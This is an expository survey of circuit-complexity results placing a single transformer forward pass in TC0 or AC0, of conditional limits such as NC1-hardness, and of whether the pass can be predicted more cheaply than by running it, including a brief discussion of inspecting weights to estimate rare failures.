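# Circuit-complexity limits on a single transformer forward pass, and whether the pass can be predicted more cheaply than by running it

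## What a forward pass is, and what it would mean to predict one cheaply

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to those scores. To write a paragraph, a program runs a pass, uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

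Complexity theorists, who sort problems by the time, memory and circuitry needed to solve them, have studied what a single pass can and cannot compute. Their results bear on whether anyone can find out what a pass will produce, or some property of its output, with substantially less computation than running it takes. A predictor is a procedure that gives such an answer without carrying out the pass.

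### Inside a layer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard definition. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers, each with two parts, then updates the resulting vectors.

The attention part moves information between positions. For each position i, the layer multiplies the current vector by three trained matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. In a language model, j can only be i or an earlier position. The softmax function exponentiates each score for position i and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the value vectors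 with those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel, and the layer sums their results.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It computes W₂·max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which means it multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds another constant vector.

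Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to what was there, so every position carries a running sum up through the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into scores for the next token. (Real models also rescale the vectors inside each layer, a detail that matters for some of the proofs.)

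Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so it does not grow with the input. A model with 80 layers applies all 80 to a ten-word question or a novel. The work inside each layer does grow with the input. A single attention head computes about 500,000 scores on 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion on 100,000 tokens, ten thousand times as many. The scores within a layer do not depend on each other, so a machine with enough processors can compute them all at once.

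Attention sums over all the positions, and a machine that adds two numbers at a time needs more rounds of addition as the input gets longer. Whether a layer counts as a fixed number of steps therefore depends on what one step may do, which circuit complexity defines precisely.

### Circuits and their classes

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Input bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and one gate gives the output. Counting the gates gives the circuit's size. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Size corresponds roughly to total work, and depth to the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

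A circuit handles inputs of only one length. To study a problem at all lengths, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. This is an idealisation, since every real model has a maximum input length. But *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that fixing a maximum makes every problem finite and erases many useful distinctions, and that the maximum in practice keeps rising. Because of the idealisation, a theorem about growth does not by itself give the length at which a particular model will fail.

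Circuit families also need a limit on how their circuits are chosen. If the answer to a yes-or-no problem depends only on the length of the input, then for each length there is a trivial circuit that always outputs the right answer, even if no algorithm could work out the right answer for every length. Strobl and colleagues use this example to show that unrestricted families "solve" undecidable problems. Uniformity rules this out by requiring a single simple algorithm to generate the circuit for every input length n. The strictest version in common use allows that algorithm only logarithmic time to answer questions such as "what type is gate 17?" and "does gate 17 feed gate 40?". Uniformity will matter for predictors too, because if a predictor works only because somebody built the answers into it, its running time leaves out the work of finding them.

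Five classes recur in the work on transformers. Each contains the one above it in the table, taking all the circuit families as uniform.

| Class | What it allows | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Do all the 0s in a string come before all the 1s? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
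| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, polynomial size; gates with at most two inputs | Does a given sequence of shuffles of five cups put every cup back where it started? |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only as log n | In a network of two-way roads, is there a route from one town to another? |
| P | A computer whose running time is polynomial in n | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

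Mathematicians have proved only one of the four steps in this chain to be strict. Majority is in TC0 and provably not in AC0, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Researchers strongly believe the other three steps are strict too, but haven't proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. The last three examples in the table were chosen because each is complete for its class, meaning that every problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. If the cup-shuffling problem were in TC0, for example, all of NC1 would be too.

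Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a forward pass is in TC0. Majority gates can compute the sum over positions because each accepts any number of input bits, which lets a circuit count in constant depth.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that some processes have no shortcut. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he observed that much of theoretical physics consists of finding the outcome of a process without tracing each step. He called a process computationally irreducible when no such shortcut exists. In *A New Kind of Science*, he later wrote that predicting such a process takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

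Wolfram's favourite systems are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed local rule. Some are clearly reducible. For example, if a rule flips every cell at each step, row one million is the same as the starting row, because a million is even. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states Rule 110 in two clauses: a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, Rule 110 produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Unlike the flipping rule, it has no obvious formula for its later rows.

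Wolfram bases his argument for irreducibility on universality. He reasons that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the system's own, and that nothing is more sophisticated than a universal computer, since it can imitate any other computer. Nothing could therefore outrun a universal system, and Cook had shown that Rule 110 is one. The argument is weak because universality concerns what a system can eventually compute, not how fast. Researchers at first thought that Rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate an ordinary computer, and an imitation that slow is compatible with an enormous shortcut. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, closed this gap in the argument by showing that polynomially many steps are enough.

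P-completeness is the usual formal stand-in for irreducibility. Consider the problem of finding a cell's value after t steps, given the starting row and t. Direct simulation solves it in polynomial time. Griffeath and Moore work out in *Life Without Death is P-complete* that a one-dimensional automaton takes on the order of t² cell updates on a serial machine, or t steps on a parallel one that updates a whole row at once. The problem is P-complete if, in addition, every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A method that solved it in very few parallel steps (a power of log t, say, using polynomially many processors) would then do the same for everything in P, which most theorists think is impossible. The prototype is the circuit value problem, the last example in the table, where the obvious method evaluates the gates in order and there seems to be no way to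 skip ahead.

The stand-in is imperfect, and in ways that matter later:

- It is conditional. If P-complete problems have fast parallel algorithms after all, the conclusion fails.
- It rules out only drastic savings in serial steps. A predictor that needed √t steps instead of t would be very useful and would contradict nothing.
- It applies to a problem with many possible inputs. Wolfram also asks about one run from one starting row, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that complexity classes are not defined for that case.
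- It concerns the worst case. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, who argue that many tasks in machine learning are inherently serial, concede that a parallel method may still handle most instances that come up in practice, or give answers close enough to use.

Others have tried to define irreducibility directly. The simple definition is that the only way to reach step n is through the n−1 steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) shows why this is fragile. Someone might reach step n through n−1 slightly different steps, and the system would then fail the definition even though no work was saved. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, offer a definition that allows for such near-copies, and prove that no computation of the nth state of an irreducible system can be faster than simulating it. We can use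 the theorem only after someone has shown that a particular system meets the definition.

A single forward pass is not a candidate for irreducibility by the P-completeness standard, because it is in TC0, near the bottom of the chain of complexity classes, and has hardly any serial steps to skip. This argument does not extend to long generated text, where each pass depends on the token before. Even a single pass may still take a lot of computation to predict.

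### Three ways to be reducible

Adding a million numbers one after another takes a chain of 999,999 steps. Pairing the numbers off, adding all the pairs at once, and repeating with the results cuts the serial depth to 20 rounds, but the total work is still 999,999 additions. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million, the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the sum in three operations, which reduces the total work as well. That list also has a short description, "the whole numbers up to a million", while a typical list of a million random numbers has no description much shorter than the list itself.

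"Reducible" can mean fewer serial steps, less total work, or a shorter description, and a computation can be reducible in one sense but not another. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to separate total work from depth, the number of serial steps. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Reducing depth can even increase total work, since making a network shallower sometimes requires making it exponentially wider.

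A short description of a system does not guarantee that the system is easy to predict. Rule 110 can be described in one sentence, yet predicting it is P-complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation working on AI alignment theory, gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without outside training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle describe its weights completely, but recovering the weights from that description means repeating the entire training run. Conversely, a table of the network's answers to every possible input would reduce prediction to a single lookup, but it would be vastly larger than the network.

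A forward pass already has few serial steps, so the remaining questions concern total work and description. A theorem that places the pass in TC0 bounds the work only by some polynomial, and running the pass already meets that bound.

### Kinds of predictor

The requirements on the predictor also matter. An exact predictor reproduces the scores or the chosen token, while an approximate one may be off by a stated margin. A worst-case predictor must be right on every input, and an average-case predictor must be right on most inputs from a stated distribution. A black-box predictor has access only to inputs and outputs, while a white-box predictor also has the weights. These choices are largely independent, and a proof about one combination may not apply to others. For example, a proof that no method using less computation than the pass is right on every input doesn't rule out one that is right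 on 99% of ordinary text.

The baseline for judging a predictor's compute depends on what it predicts. For a single output, the natural baseline is one forward pass. Some predictors instead target a property over all inputs, such as whether the network ever produces a certain token, or how often. Running the network can settle such a question only by brute force. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, so a predictor could use as much compute as a billion passes and still need far less than running the network on every prompt.

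ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a network's output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold together, each of which holds on one input in a million. The rate of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three rates separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply them. The example assumes that someone has already found the three conditions and has grounds for calling them independent, which is the hard part. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* provides a real but modest case, using simple feed-forward networks with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output over random inputs "without running the model even once", and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. In the terms above, that predictor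 is approximate and white-box, and its target is a property over all inputs. However, these networks are untrained and very different from a language model.

### Why inspectors care

Anyone who hopes to guarantee a network's behavior by examining its weights needs a predictor of this last sort. The guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody chose or sampled for testing, including any on which the network behaves badly, even if they are only one in 10¹⁸. It has to come from the weights because there are no observed failures to learn from. If no predictor takes less computation than running the network, examining the weights adds nothing to testing.

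Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that people can guarantee a system's behaviour in advance only if it is computationally reducible, which prevents it from making full use of computation. He argues that training picks out whatever processes happen to work, and that most of these are irreducible, so a detailed account of why a network does what it does will generally not exist. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility but doubts that they will coincide with what people want to know. His evidence comes from very small models that are closer to cellular automata than to transformers, and he judges their inner workings to be irreducible from how complicated they look, without proof.

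ARC is betting against Wolfram's view, though the two positions are not exact opposites. Wolfram mainly denies that there will be an explanation a person could follow, and ARC does not expect one either. ARC allows an explanation to be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's failure rate with less computation than testing would take.

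## Proofs that one forward pass is a constant-depth threshold circuit

A forward pass is in TC0 if, for each input length n, a circuit of majority gates gives the same output as the network, with a depth that doesn't depend on n and a size polynomial in n. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) constructs such circuits for networks with softmax attention. The construction works for any weights, trained or random. Its main requirement is a limit on how much the network can store at each position.

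The assumption limits the vector at each position to c·log n bits, for some constant c (logarithms here are to base 2). A position in a text of a million tokens takes about 20 bits to write down, so a vector of this size can hold a token's own position and point to a few others, but it cannot hold a long input in full. Earlier proofs that transformers can imitate any computer depended on numbers of unlimited precision, which this assumption rules out.

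### Arithmetic in constant depth

A circuit can compute any function of a few short numbers with a lookup table. If the input has c·log n bits in total, it has only n^c possible values. The circuit has one AND gate for each value, which outputs 1 when the input matches that value. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. With NOT gates in front, the circuit has depth three and size about n^c. Depth three is therefore enough to multiply or divide two short numbers without majority gates, even though AC0 circuits cannot multiply two n-bit numbers in general.

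A lookup table can't add n numbers, because it would need a row for every combination of them, and the number of rows would be more than exponential in n. Majority gates can be used instead. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least k of its other inputs are 1. If the n numbers are written under one another in binary, threshold gates for each k together give the exact number of 1s in a column, and a few more gates write that count in binary, using about log n digits. Doing this for every column at once turns the n numbers into about log n numbers with the same total, so a million numbers become 20. AND, OR and NOT gates can add that few numbers in constant depth.

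Networks use floating-point numbers, each a short string of digits multiplied by a power of two. Merrill and Sabharwal turn each one into a whole number by shifting its digits, add these exactly, and round the total back to the original format. With c·log n bits per number, the powers of two are small enough that the shifted numbers have only polynomially many digits, so TC0 circuits can add them. For 32-bit numbers in their format, the rounding changes the total by at most about one part in 16,000.

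Softmax also needs the exponential function. For short numbers, the circuit can use another lookup table. For longer ones, Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, gives a full method. The circuit writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). Then exp(x) = 2^k·exp(r). Multiplying by 2^k only shifts the binary digits, and the first terms of the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + … approximate exp(r). If x is 10, then k is 14 and r is about 0.296. The first six terms give 1.344388, and multiplying by 2¹⁴ gives 22,026.45, against a true value of 22,026.47.

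The number of terms the circuit needs grows in proportion to the number of accurate bits. The circuit computes all the terms in parallel and adds them at once, so more accuracy requires more gates but no more depth. The powers and factorials in the series are long products, and each term needs a division. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that uniform TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers together and divide. A similar series gives the square root that a layer uses to rescale its vectors.

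### One head, one layer, the whole stack

The circuit for a single attention head at position i uses these parts and follows the definition of attention almost line by line. Let D be the fixed depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

1. For every position j, a lookup table takes the vectors at i and j and returns the exponentiated score. This takes depth 3.
2. An addition circuit sums the n scores to get the total that softmax divides by. This takes depth D.
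3. For every j, another table divides the score by that total and multiplies the result by the vector at j. This takes depth 3.
4. A second addition circuit sums the n weighted vectors. This takes depth D.

The rest of the layer, including the feed-forward part, the rescaling and the running sum, works on one position at a time. A final table of depth 3 computes all of it, bringing the layer's total depth to 9 + 2D. Other heads and positions have their own copies of these circuits running in parallel, which adds gates but not depth.

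Before the first layer, a table of depth 3 turns each token and its position into the starting vector. A network with L layers therefore has a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For the 80-layer model of the previous section, the depth is 723 + 160D, regardless of input length. The circuit's size is the sum of a fixed number of polynomials, so it is also polynomial.

Proving that the circuits are uniform takes more work. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program can print the circuit for any n while storing only a few counters, such as the current layer, position and table row. To fill in a row, the program has to compute one of the network's functions on that row's input, so the proof also requires those functions to be computable in logarithmic memory.

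The proof depends on few details of attention. The attention score can be any function of two vectors that runs in logarithmic memory, and the function applied at each position can be any that meets the same memory limit. The circuit stays shallow because each layer updates all positions at once from the layer below. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. The proof also holds for any weights, so no training method can produce a transformer that exceeds the bound. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound the accuracy that any transformer can reach when it answers without written reasoning.

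### Counting with one head

The lookup tables need only AND, OR and NOT gates, so the additions alone put the circuit in TC0 instead of the smaller class AC0. A simple example shows that no other proof could lower the bound to AC0.

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s, and one head's query matrix is zero. Every score is then 0, so softmax gives each of the n positions the same weight, 1/n. If the value is 1 for a token "1" and 0 for a token "0", the head's output at the last position is the share of 1s in the string. For 1011010, that is 4/7, or about 0.57. The feed-forward part subtracts 1/2 and sets negative results to zero, so the outcome is positive exactly when more than half the tokens are 1s.

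This one-layer network computes the majority function, which is in TC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that majority is not in AC0. The network needs enough precision to separate the two shares nearest to one half. In a string of odd length n, these differ by 1/n, so the network needs about log n bits, which is the amount the theorem allows.

Merrill and Sabharwal extend this trick to whole circuits. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that it reads a description of a threshold circuit, followed by an input, and returns the circuit's output. Each level of gates takes two layers. The first layer copies to each wire the value of the gate it comes from. The second averages the values on each gate's incoming wires to get the share of 1s, and compares that share with the gate's threshold. A transformer with 2d layers can therefore evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d that appears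 in its prompt.

This network is also easy to predict. An ordinary program could read the description and evaluate the gates one by one, with work roughly proportional to the description's length, whereas the network's attention heads compute a score for every pair of tokens. Whoever writes that program has to know what the network is doing, and here they know because they chose the weights.

### How researchers relaxed the assumptions

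The first containment proofs covered hard attention, a simplified kind of attention in which each position copies the vector of the single position with the highest score. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022, building on work by Hahn, that such networks are in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this holds even if the numbers are rationals of unlimited precision.

The reason is a counting argument. With one head, a position's new vector depends on two old vectors, its own and the one it copies, so the number of possible vectors at most squares with each layer. That number starts at n times the vocabulary size and stays polynomial in n after a fixed number of layers. Each vector can therefore be represented by a label of O(log n) bits, however many digits its numbers have, and lookup tables on these labels can replace the layer's arithmetic. Finding the highest score needs only comparisons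 between pairs, which AND and OR gates can combine. A network of this kind never adds up more than a few numbers, so it can't compute majority.

Attention heads in real models spread their weight over many positions. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) modelled this more closely with saturated attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among all the positions tied for the highest score. The majority example is the special case in which every position is tied. Saturated attention raises the bound from AC0 to TC0, but their circuits were non-uniform, which made the bound hard to compare with ordinary classes such as L and P.

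*The Parallelism Tradeoff* removed both restrictions by allowing any attention function and making the circuits uniform, meaning that a program with logarithmic memory can print them. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result for the strictest kind of uniformity, which allows the program only logarithmic time. This makes the class smaller and the bound stronger, and complexity theorists have proved some impossibility results only for the smaller class.

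One possible way out remained. All these softmax results assume O(log n) bits, so perhaps the limitation came from the rounding, and a transformer as defined on paper, with real numbers, could do more. Chiang closes most of this gap with three results, all for the strictest kind of uniformity:

- Networks that average over the tied top scorers are in TC0 with no rounding at all, if their weights are fractions and the network leaves out the rescaling step.
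- Softmax networks are in TC0 when each number has polynomially many bits.
- For any exact softmax network, a TC0 circuit can compute its output with an error of at most 2^(−q(n)), where q can be any polynomial.

The proof of the first result represents every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. Averaging n fractions requires a common denominator, which can make them n times as long. After L layers, the fractions have on the order of p·n^L bits, where p is the number of bits that encode a position. This is polynomial in n because L is fixed, but for 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, n^L is 10²⁴⁰.

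The second result needs a new way to add, because exponents can have polynomially many bits, and shifting a number by such an exponent could make it exponentially long. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude, with wide gaps between blocks. The block with the largest total determines the leading digits of the sum. The next block matters only if the first total lands exactly halfway between two representable numbers, in which case its sign alone determines which way to round.

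The third result implies that an exact softmax network can compute something outside TC0 only if its yes and no answers differ by less than every such error bound. No physical computer could read an answer that depends on such small differences. Chiang says that even the precision levels in these theorems are far beyond what anyone could use in practice, but values the theorems because they rule out the idea that more precise arithmetic would lift the limit.

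The proofs also cover rotary embeddings, which many models use to encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors through an angle that depends on the position. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) applies Chiang's arithmetic to models with these embeddings, and a survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), reports that they stay within the same uniform TC0.

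### Constant precision and growing precision

Extra precision doesn't help, but the network can compute less if each number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input. In the majority example, for long enough inputs, the weight 1/n falls below the smallest positive number the network can represent, so the head can no longer average over the whole text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a whole forward pass at constant precision is in AC0. They round after every addition, as hardware does. The running total can then take only a fixed number of values, so a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, can add a long list of numbers. Adding the same number to two running totals and rounding never reverses their order. Repeatedly adding one number can therefore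 move a total in one direction until it stops changing, but cannot make it oscillate.

To track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, a machine has to switch between two states at each 1, and rounded addition cannot do this. AC0 circuits can simulate any automaton without such cycles.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in machine learning, keeps eight significant bits. If a program starts at zero and keeps adding 1 in this format, the total sticks at 256, because 257 has no exact representation and rounds back down. In the usual 32-bit format, the total sticks at 16,777,216. A constant-precision head can still detect whether a given token occurs anywhere in the text, because the total stays above zero after it sticks, but the head can't count occurrences beyond that point.

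Li and colleagues also object that the earlier TC0 proofs compute each sum exactly and round only once, at the end. Rounding after every addition makes the result depend on the order of the numbers, and the column-counting method works only when the order doesn't matter. They repair the proof for fixed-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point, again with O(log n) bits. They leave open whether the pass is still in TC0 with floating-point numbers of that length. Chiang mentions the objection but keeps the convention of rounding once at the end.

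The gap is probably small. A computer that adds numbers in sequence and rounds each time needs to store only the running total, which takes logarithmic memory. So even if a pass that adds this way turned out not to be in TC0, it would still be in L, two steps higher in the chain of classes.

Most of these theorems are upper bounds, and they leave open how much of AC0 or TC0 a transformer can reach. One obstacle is that attention does work proportional to n², while circuits in these classes may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, get exact answers by appending polynomially many filler tokens to the input, which gives the network more positions to compute in. They also require each position's vector to store at least on the order of log n bits in total across its entries, because otherwise the network couldn't tell the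 positions apart.

Under those two conditions, the precision of each number is the only design choice that affects what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute. The network can compute exactly the functions in AC0 if the precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it grows at least as fast as log n. Softmax attention and attention that averages over the positions tied for the highest score give the same class.

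A constant-precision network stays in AC0 even with polynomially many entries per vector, because it still cannot count without limit. With logarithmic precision, vectors of constant length are enough for all of TC0. These equivalences allow a different network for each input length, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can construct it. They also assume fixed-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues warn that the upper bounds in particular may not carry over to floating point.

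### From circuit families to a deployed model

AC0 understates what a deployed model can do at the input lengths people use, although these theorems strictly place it there because it has a fixed number of bits per number. Counting to a million takes 20 bits, which fit in a 32-bit running total, so over such inputs the model behaves more like one whose precision grows with log n. Merrill and Sabharwal justify their assumption similarly, since 16 or 32 bits is small next to the length of the input but enough to index it. Engineers often store the weights in fewer bits than the activations. The comparison still holds, because the TC0 result of Svete and colleagues needs growing precision only in the activations.

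At fixed sizes, one bit of precision can change what a transformer can compute. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) proves that for every p there is a function that a transformer of the kind it analyses can compute with p bits of precision but not with p − 1.

A polynomial-size circuit can also be too large to build. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the last table in each layer takes the outputs of all the heads and the position's old vector as input. With 64 heads and c = 1, it has n⁶⁵ rows. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is 10¹⁹⁵ rows for one position in one layer. Running the network takes far less computation than using this circuit would. The proof shows that the pass needs few serial steps, but it doesn't give a way to predict the output with less total computation than running the network.

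The theorem is informative about the transformer design, not about a particular deployed model. If engineers keep the number of layers fixed and let the text get longer, the depth of the computation stays the same. But a deployed model has a maximum input length, so it computes one finite function. Every finite function has a circuit of depth three, namely a table of all possible inputs, so saying that a particular model "is in TC0" means nothing if taken literally.

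Merrill and Sabharwal add the caveat that a transformer may still solve problems outside TC0 when n is small, and "small" can include every length that matters in practice. For example, the five-cup problem from the previous section is not in TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, but a network can solve it by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A million shuffles take 20 rounds, or 40 layers at two layers per round, and the model in the example has 80. With the right weights, it could track the cups through a million shuffles in one pass. The theorem would still be true, because a long enough sequence would need more layers than the model has.

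## Proofs of what one forward pass cannot compute

If a function is not in TC0, the containment theorem implies that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n) bits per number can compute it at every input length. Theorists have few proofs that a particular function lies outside TC0, so most limits on a forward pass are conditional on TC0 being smaller than some class above it, usually NC1. The unconditional limits concern extremely hard problems, networks of constant precision, and tasks that chain as many lookups as the network has layers.

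### Composing shuffles

Put five cups in a row, ABCDE. Let the swap exchange the first two cups, and let the rotation move the first cup to the end. Applying the swap, the rotation, the swap again and then the reverse rotation gives:

ABCDE → BACDE → ACDEB → CADEB → BCADE

The same four shuffles in the order swap, swap, rotation, reverse rotation put every cup back where it started, so counting how often each shuffle occurs is not enough to find the result.

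The order matters because the swap and the rotation do not commute. If every shuffle in the list were a rotation, a circuit could add up the number of places rotated, take the remainder after division by 5, and determine the final arrangement from that. TC0 circuits can add n numbers in constant depth, so they can solve this problem in constant depth too. The same is true, for the same reason, of any other set of shuffles that all commute.

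David Barrington proved in 1986 that lists of shuffles that do not commute can encode every computation in NC1. He showed how to convert any circuit of depth d whose gates have at most two inputs into a list of at most 4^d instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two fixed shuffles of five cups, depending on the bit. The full list returns every cup to its place if the circuit outputs 0, and performs one fixed shuffle that moves all five cups if it outputs 1. NC1 circuits have depth proportional to log n, so the list has polynomial length. For a depth of 2·log n, it has at most n⁴ instructions.

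In the worked example, suppose that a bit x decides whether both swaps happen, and a bit y decides whether the rotation and its reverse happen. If x is 0, the rotations cancel, and if y is 0, the swaps cancel. The cups end up as BCADE only if both bits are 1, so the four instructions compute x AND y. Replacing each instruction with a whole list applies AND to the results of those lists, and each level of nesting makes the list four times as long. A fixed shuffle at the end of a list negates its answer, which gives NOT, and AND and NOT together give OR.

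Barrington used two shuffles that each move all five cups in a cycle, because combining them in this pattern gives another such cycle, which the next level can use. If the shuffles commute, the four instructions always cancel. Some shuffles of four cups don't commute, but everything still cancels by the third level of nesting.

*Topology inside NC1* (2026) gives another consequence of the theorem, that NC1 contains exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant width can solve. Such a circuit passes only a fixed number of bits from each step to the next. This is enough to track the five cups, because they have only 120 arrangements and seven bits can record which one they are in.

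Since composing shuffles is complete for NC1, no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can do it at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

If NC1 is outside TC0 even without the uniformity requirement, such a transformer must also fail on more than a quarter of random lists at infinitely many lengths, not just on a few strange ones. This is because a circuit that was right on three quarters of random lists could be used to solve any list. Given a list a, b, c, we can pick random shuffles x, y and z and make a new list with three entries: a then x; the reverse of x, then b, then y; and the reverse of y, then c, then z. The three entries are completely random, but x and y cancel when the entries are combined, leaving the original result followed by z, which is easy to undo. Repeating this with many random shuffles and taking the most common answer corrects for the lists the circuit gets wrong.

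### Formulas and graphs

The same conditional limit applies to evaluating logical formulas such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1. Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built transformer uses two layers for each level of gates, so it can handle formulas only up to a fixed depth of nesting, but a formula with n symbols can nest almost n levels deep. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating formulas of any shape is complete for NC1, so a transformer cannot do it in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ.

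Deciding whether a network of two-way roads connects two towns is complete for L (logarithmic memory), so one pass cannot solve it if TC0 and L differ. This is a safer assumption than TC0 and NC1 differing. Because L contains NC1, TC0 must differ from L if it differs from NC1, and it could still differ from L if it equals NC1. With one-way roads, the problem is complete for NL, which contains L and allows the machine to guess as it goes, so the result needs only the still safer assumption that TC0 and NL differ.

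The obvious parallel method for both road problems finds which towns are within one road of each other, then within two, four, eight and so on. It needs about log n rounds, a number that grows slowly with n.

### Whether TC0 equals NC1, as of December 2026

Nobody appears to have separated TC0 from NC1 by early December 2026, although AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, July 2026) calls superpolynomial lower bounds for TC0 a central open problem and notes that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. One obstacle is that threshold circuits can apparently compute functions that look random, which makes the usual proof methods fail. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had posted by 7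 October, and none has a separation of TC0 from NC1 in its title. One of them proves that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but this does not show whether L is larger than TC0.

Several of the new results are lower bounds of other kinds. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes how OpenAI broke a four-decade barrier with a function that needs more than 2^√n gates in depth-three circuits of AND and OR gates. The exponent exceeds √n by a factor that grows with n. These circuits have no majority gates, so the result does not give a lower bound for TC0.

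In late November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these circuits could be much weaker than ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, so the theorem doesn't imply the matching statement about ordinary circuits.

The result closest to the question comes from an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the paper contains the first lower bound above linear size for ordinary circuits on a problem of this kind. The problem, element distinctness, is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives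 a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to ordinary circuits. For a list of N bits in total, the circuit needs on the order of N·(log N)^η gates, where η is a positive number that the proof does not calculate.

This bound holds at any depth, including the logarithmic depth of NC1, but it cannot separate NC1 from TC0. A separation needs a function that is in NC1 but outside TC0, and element distinctness is already in AC0 because a circuit can compare every pair of items at once.

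Experts disagree about how soon stronger bounds will be proved. Fortnow (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026) does not expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP, while Aaronson (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026) now feels that one "is not far". Such a proof would still leave open whether TC0 equals NC1, since both classes lie inside P.

### How close the bounds for threshold circuits come

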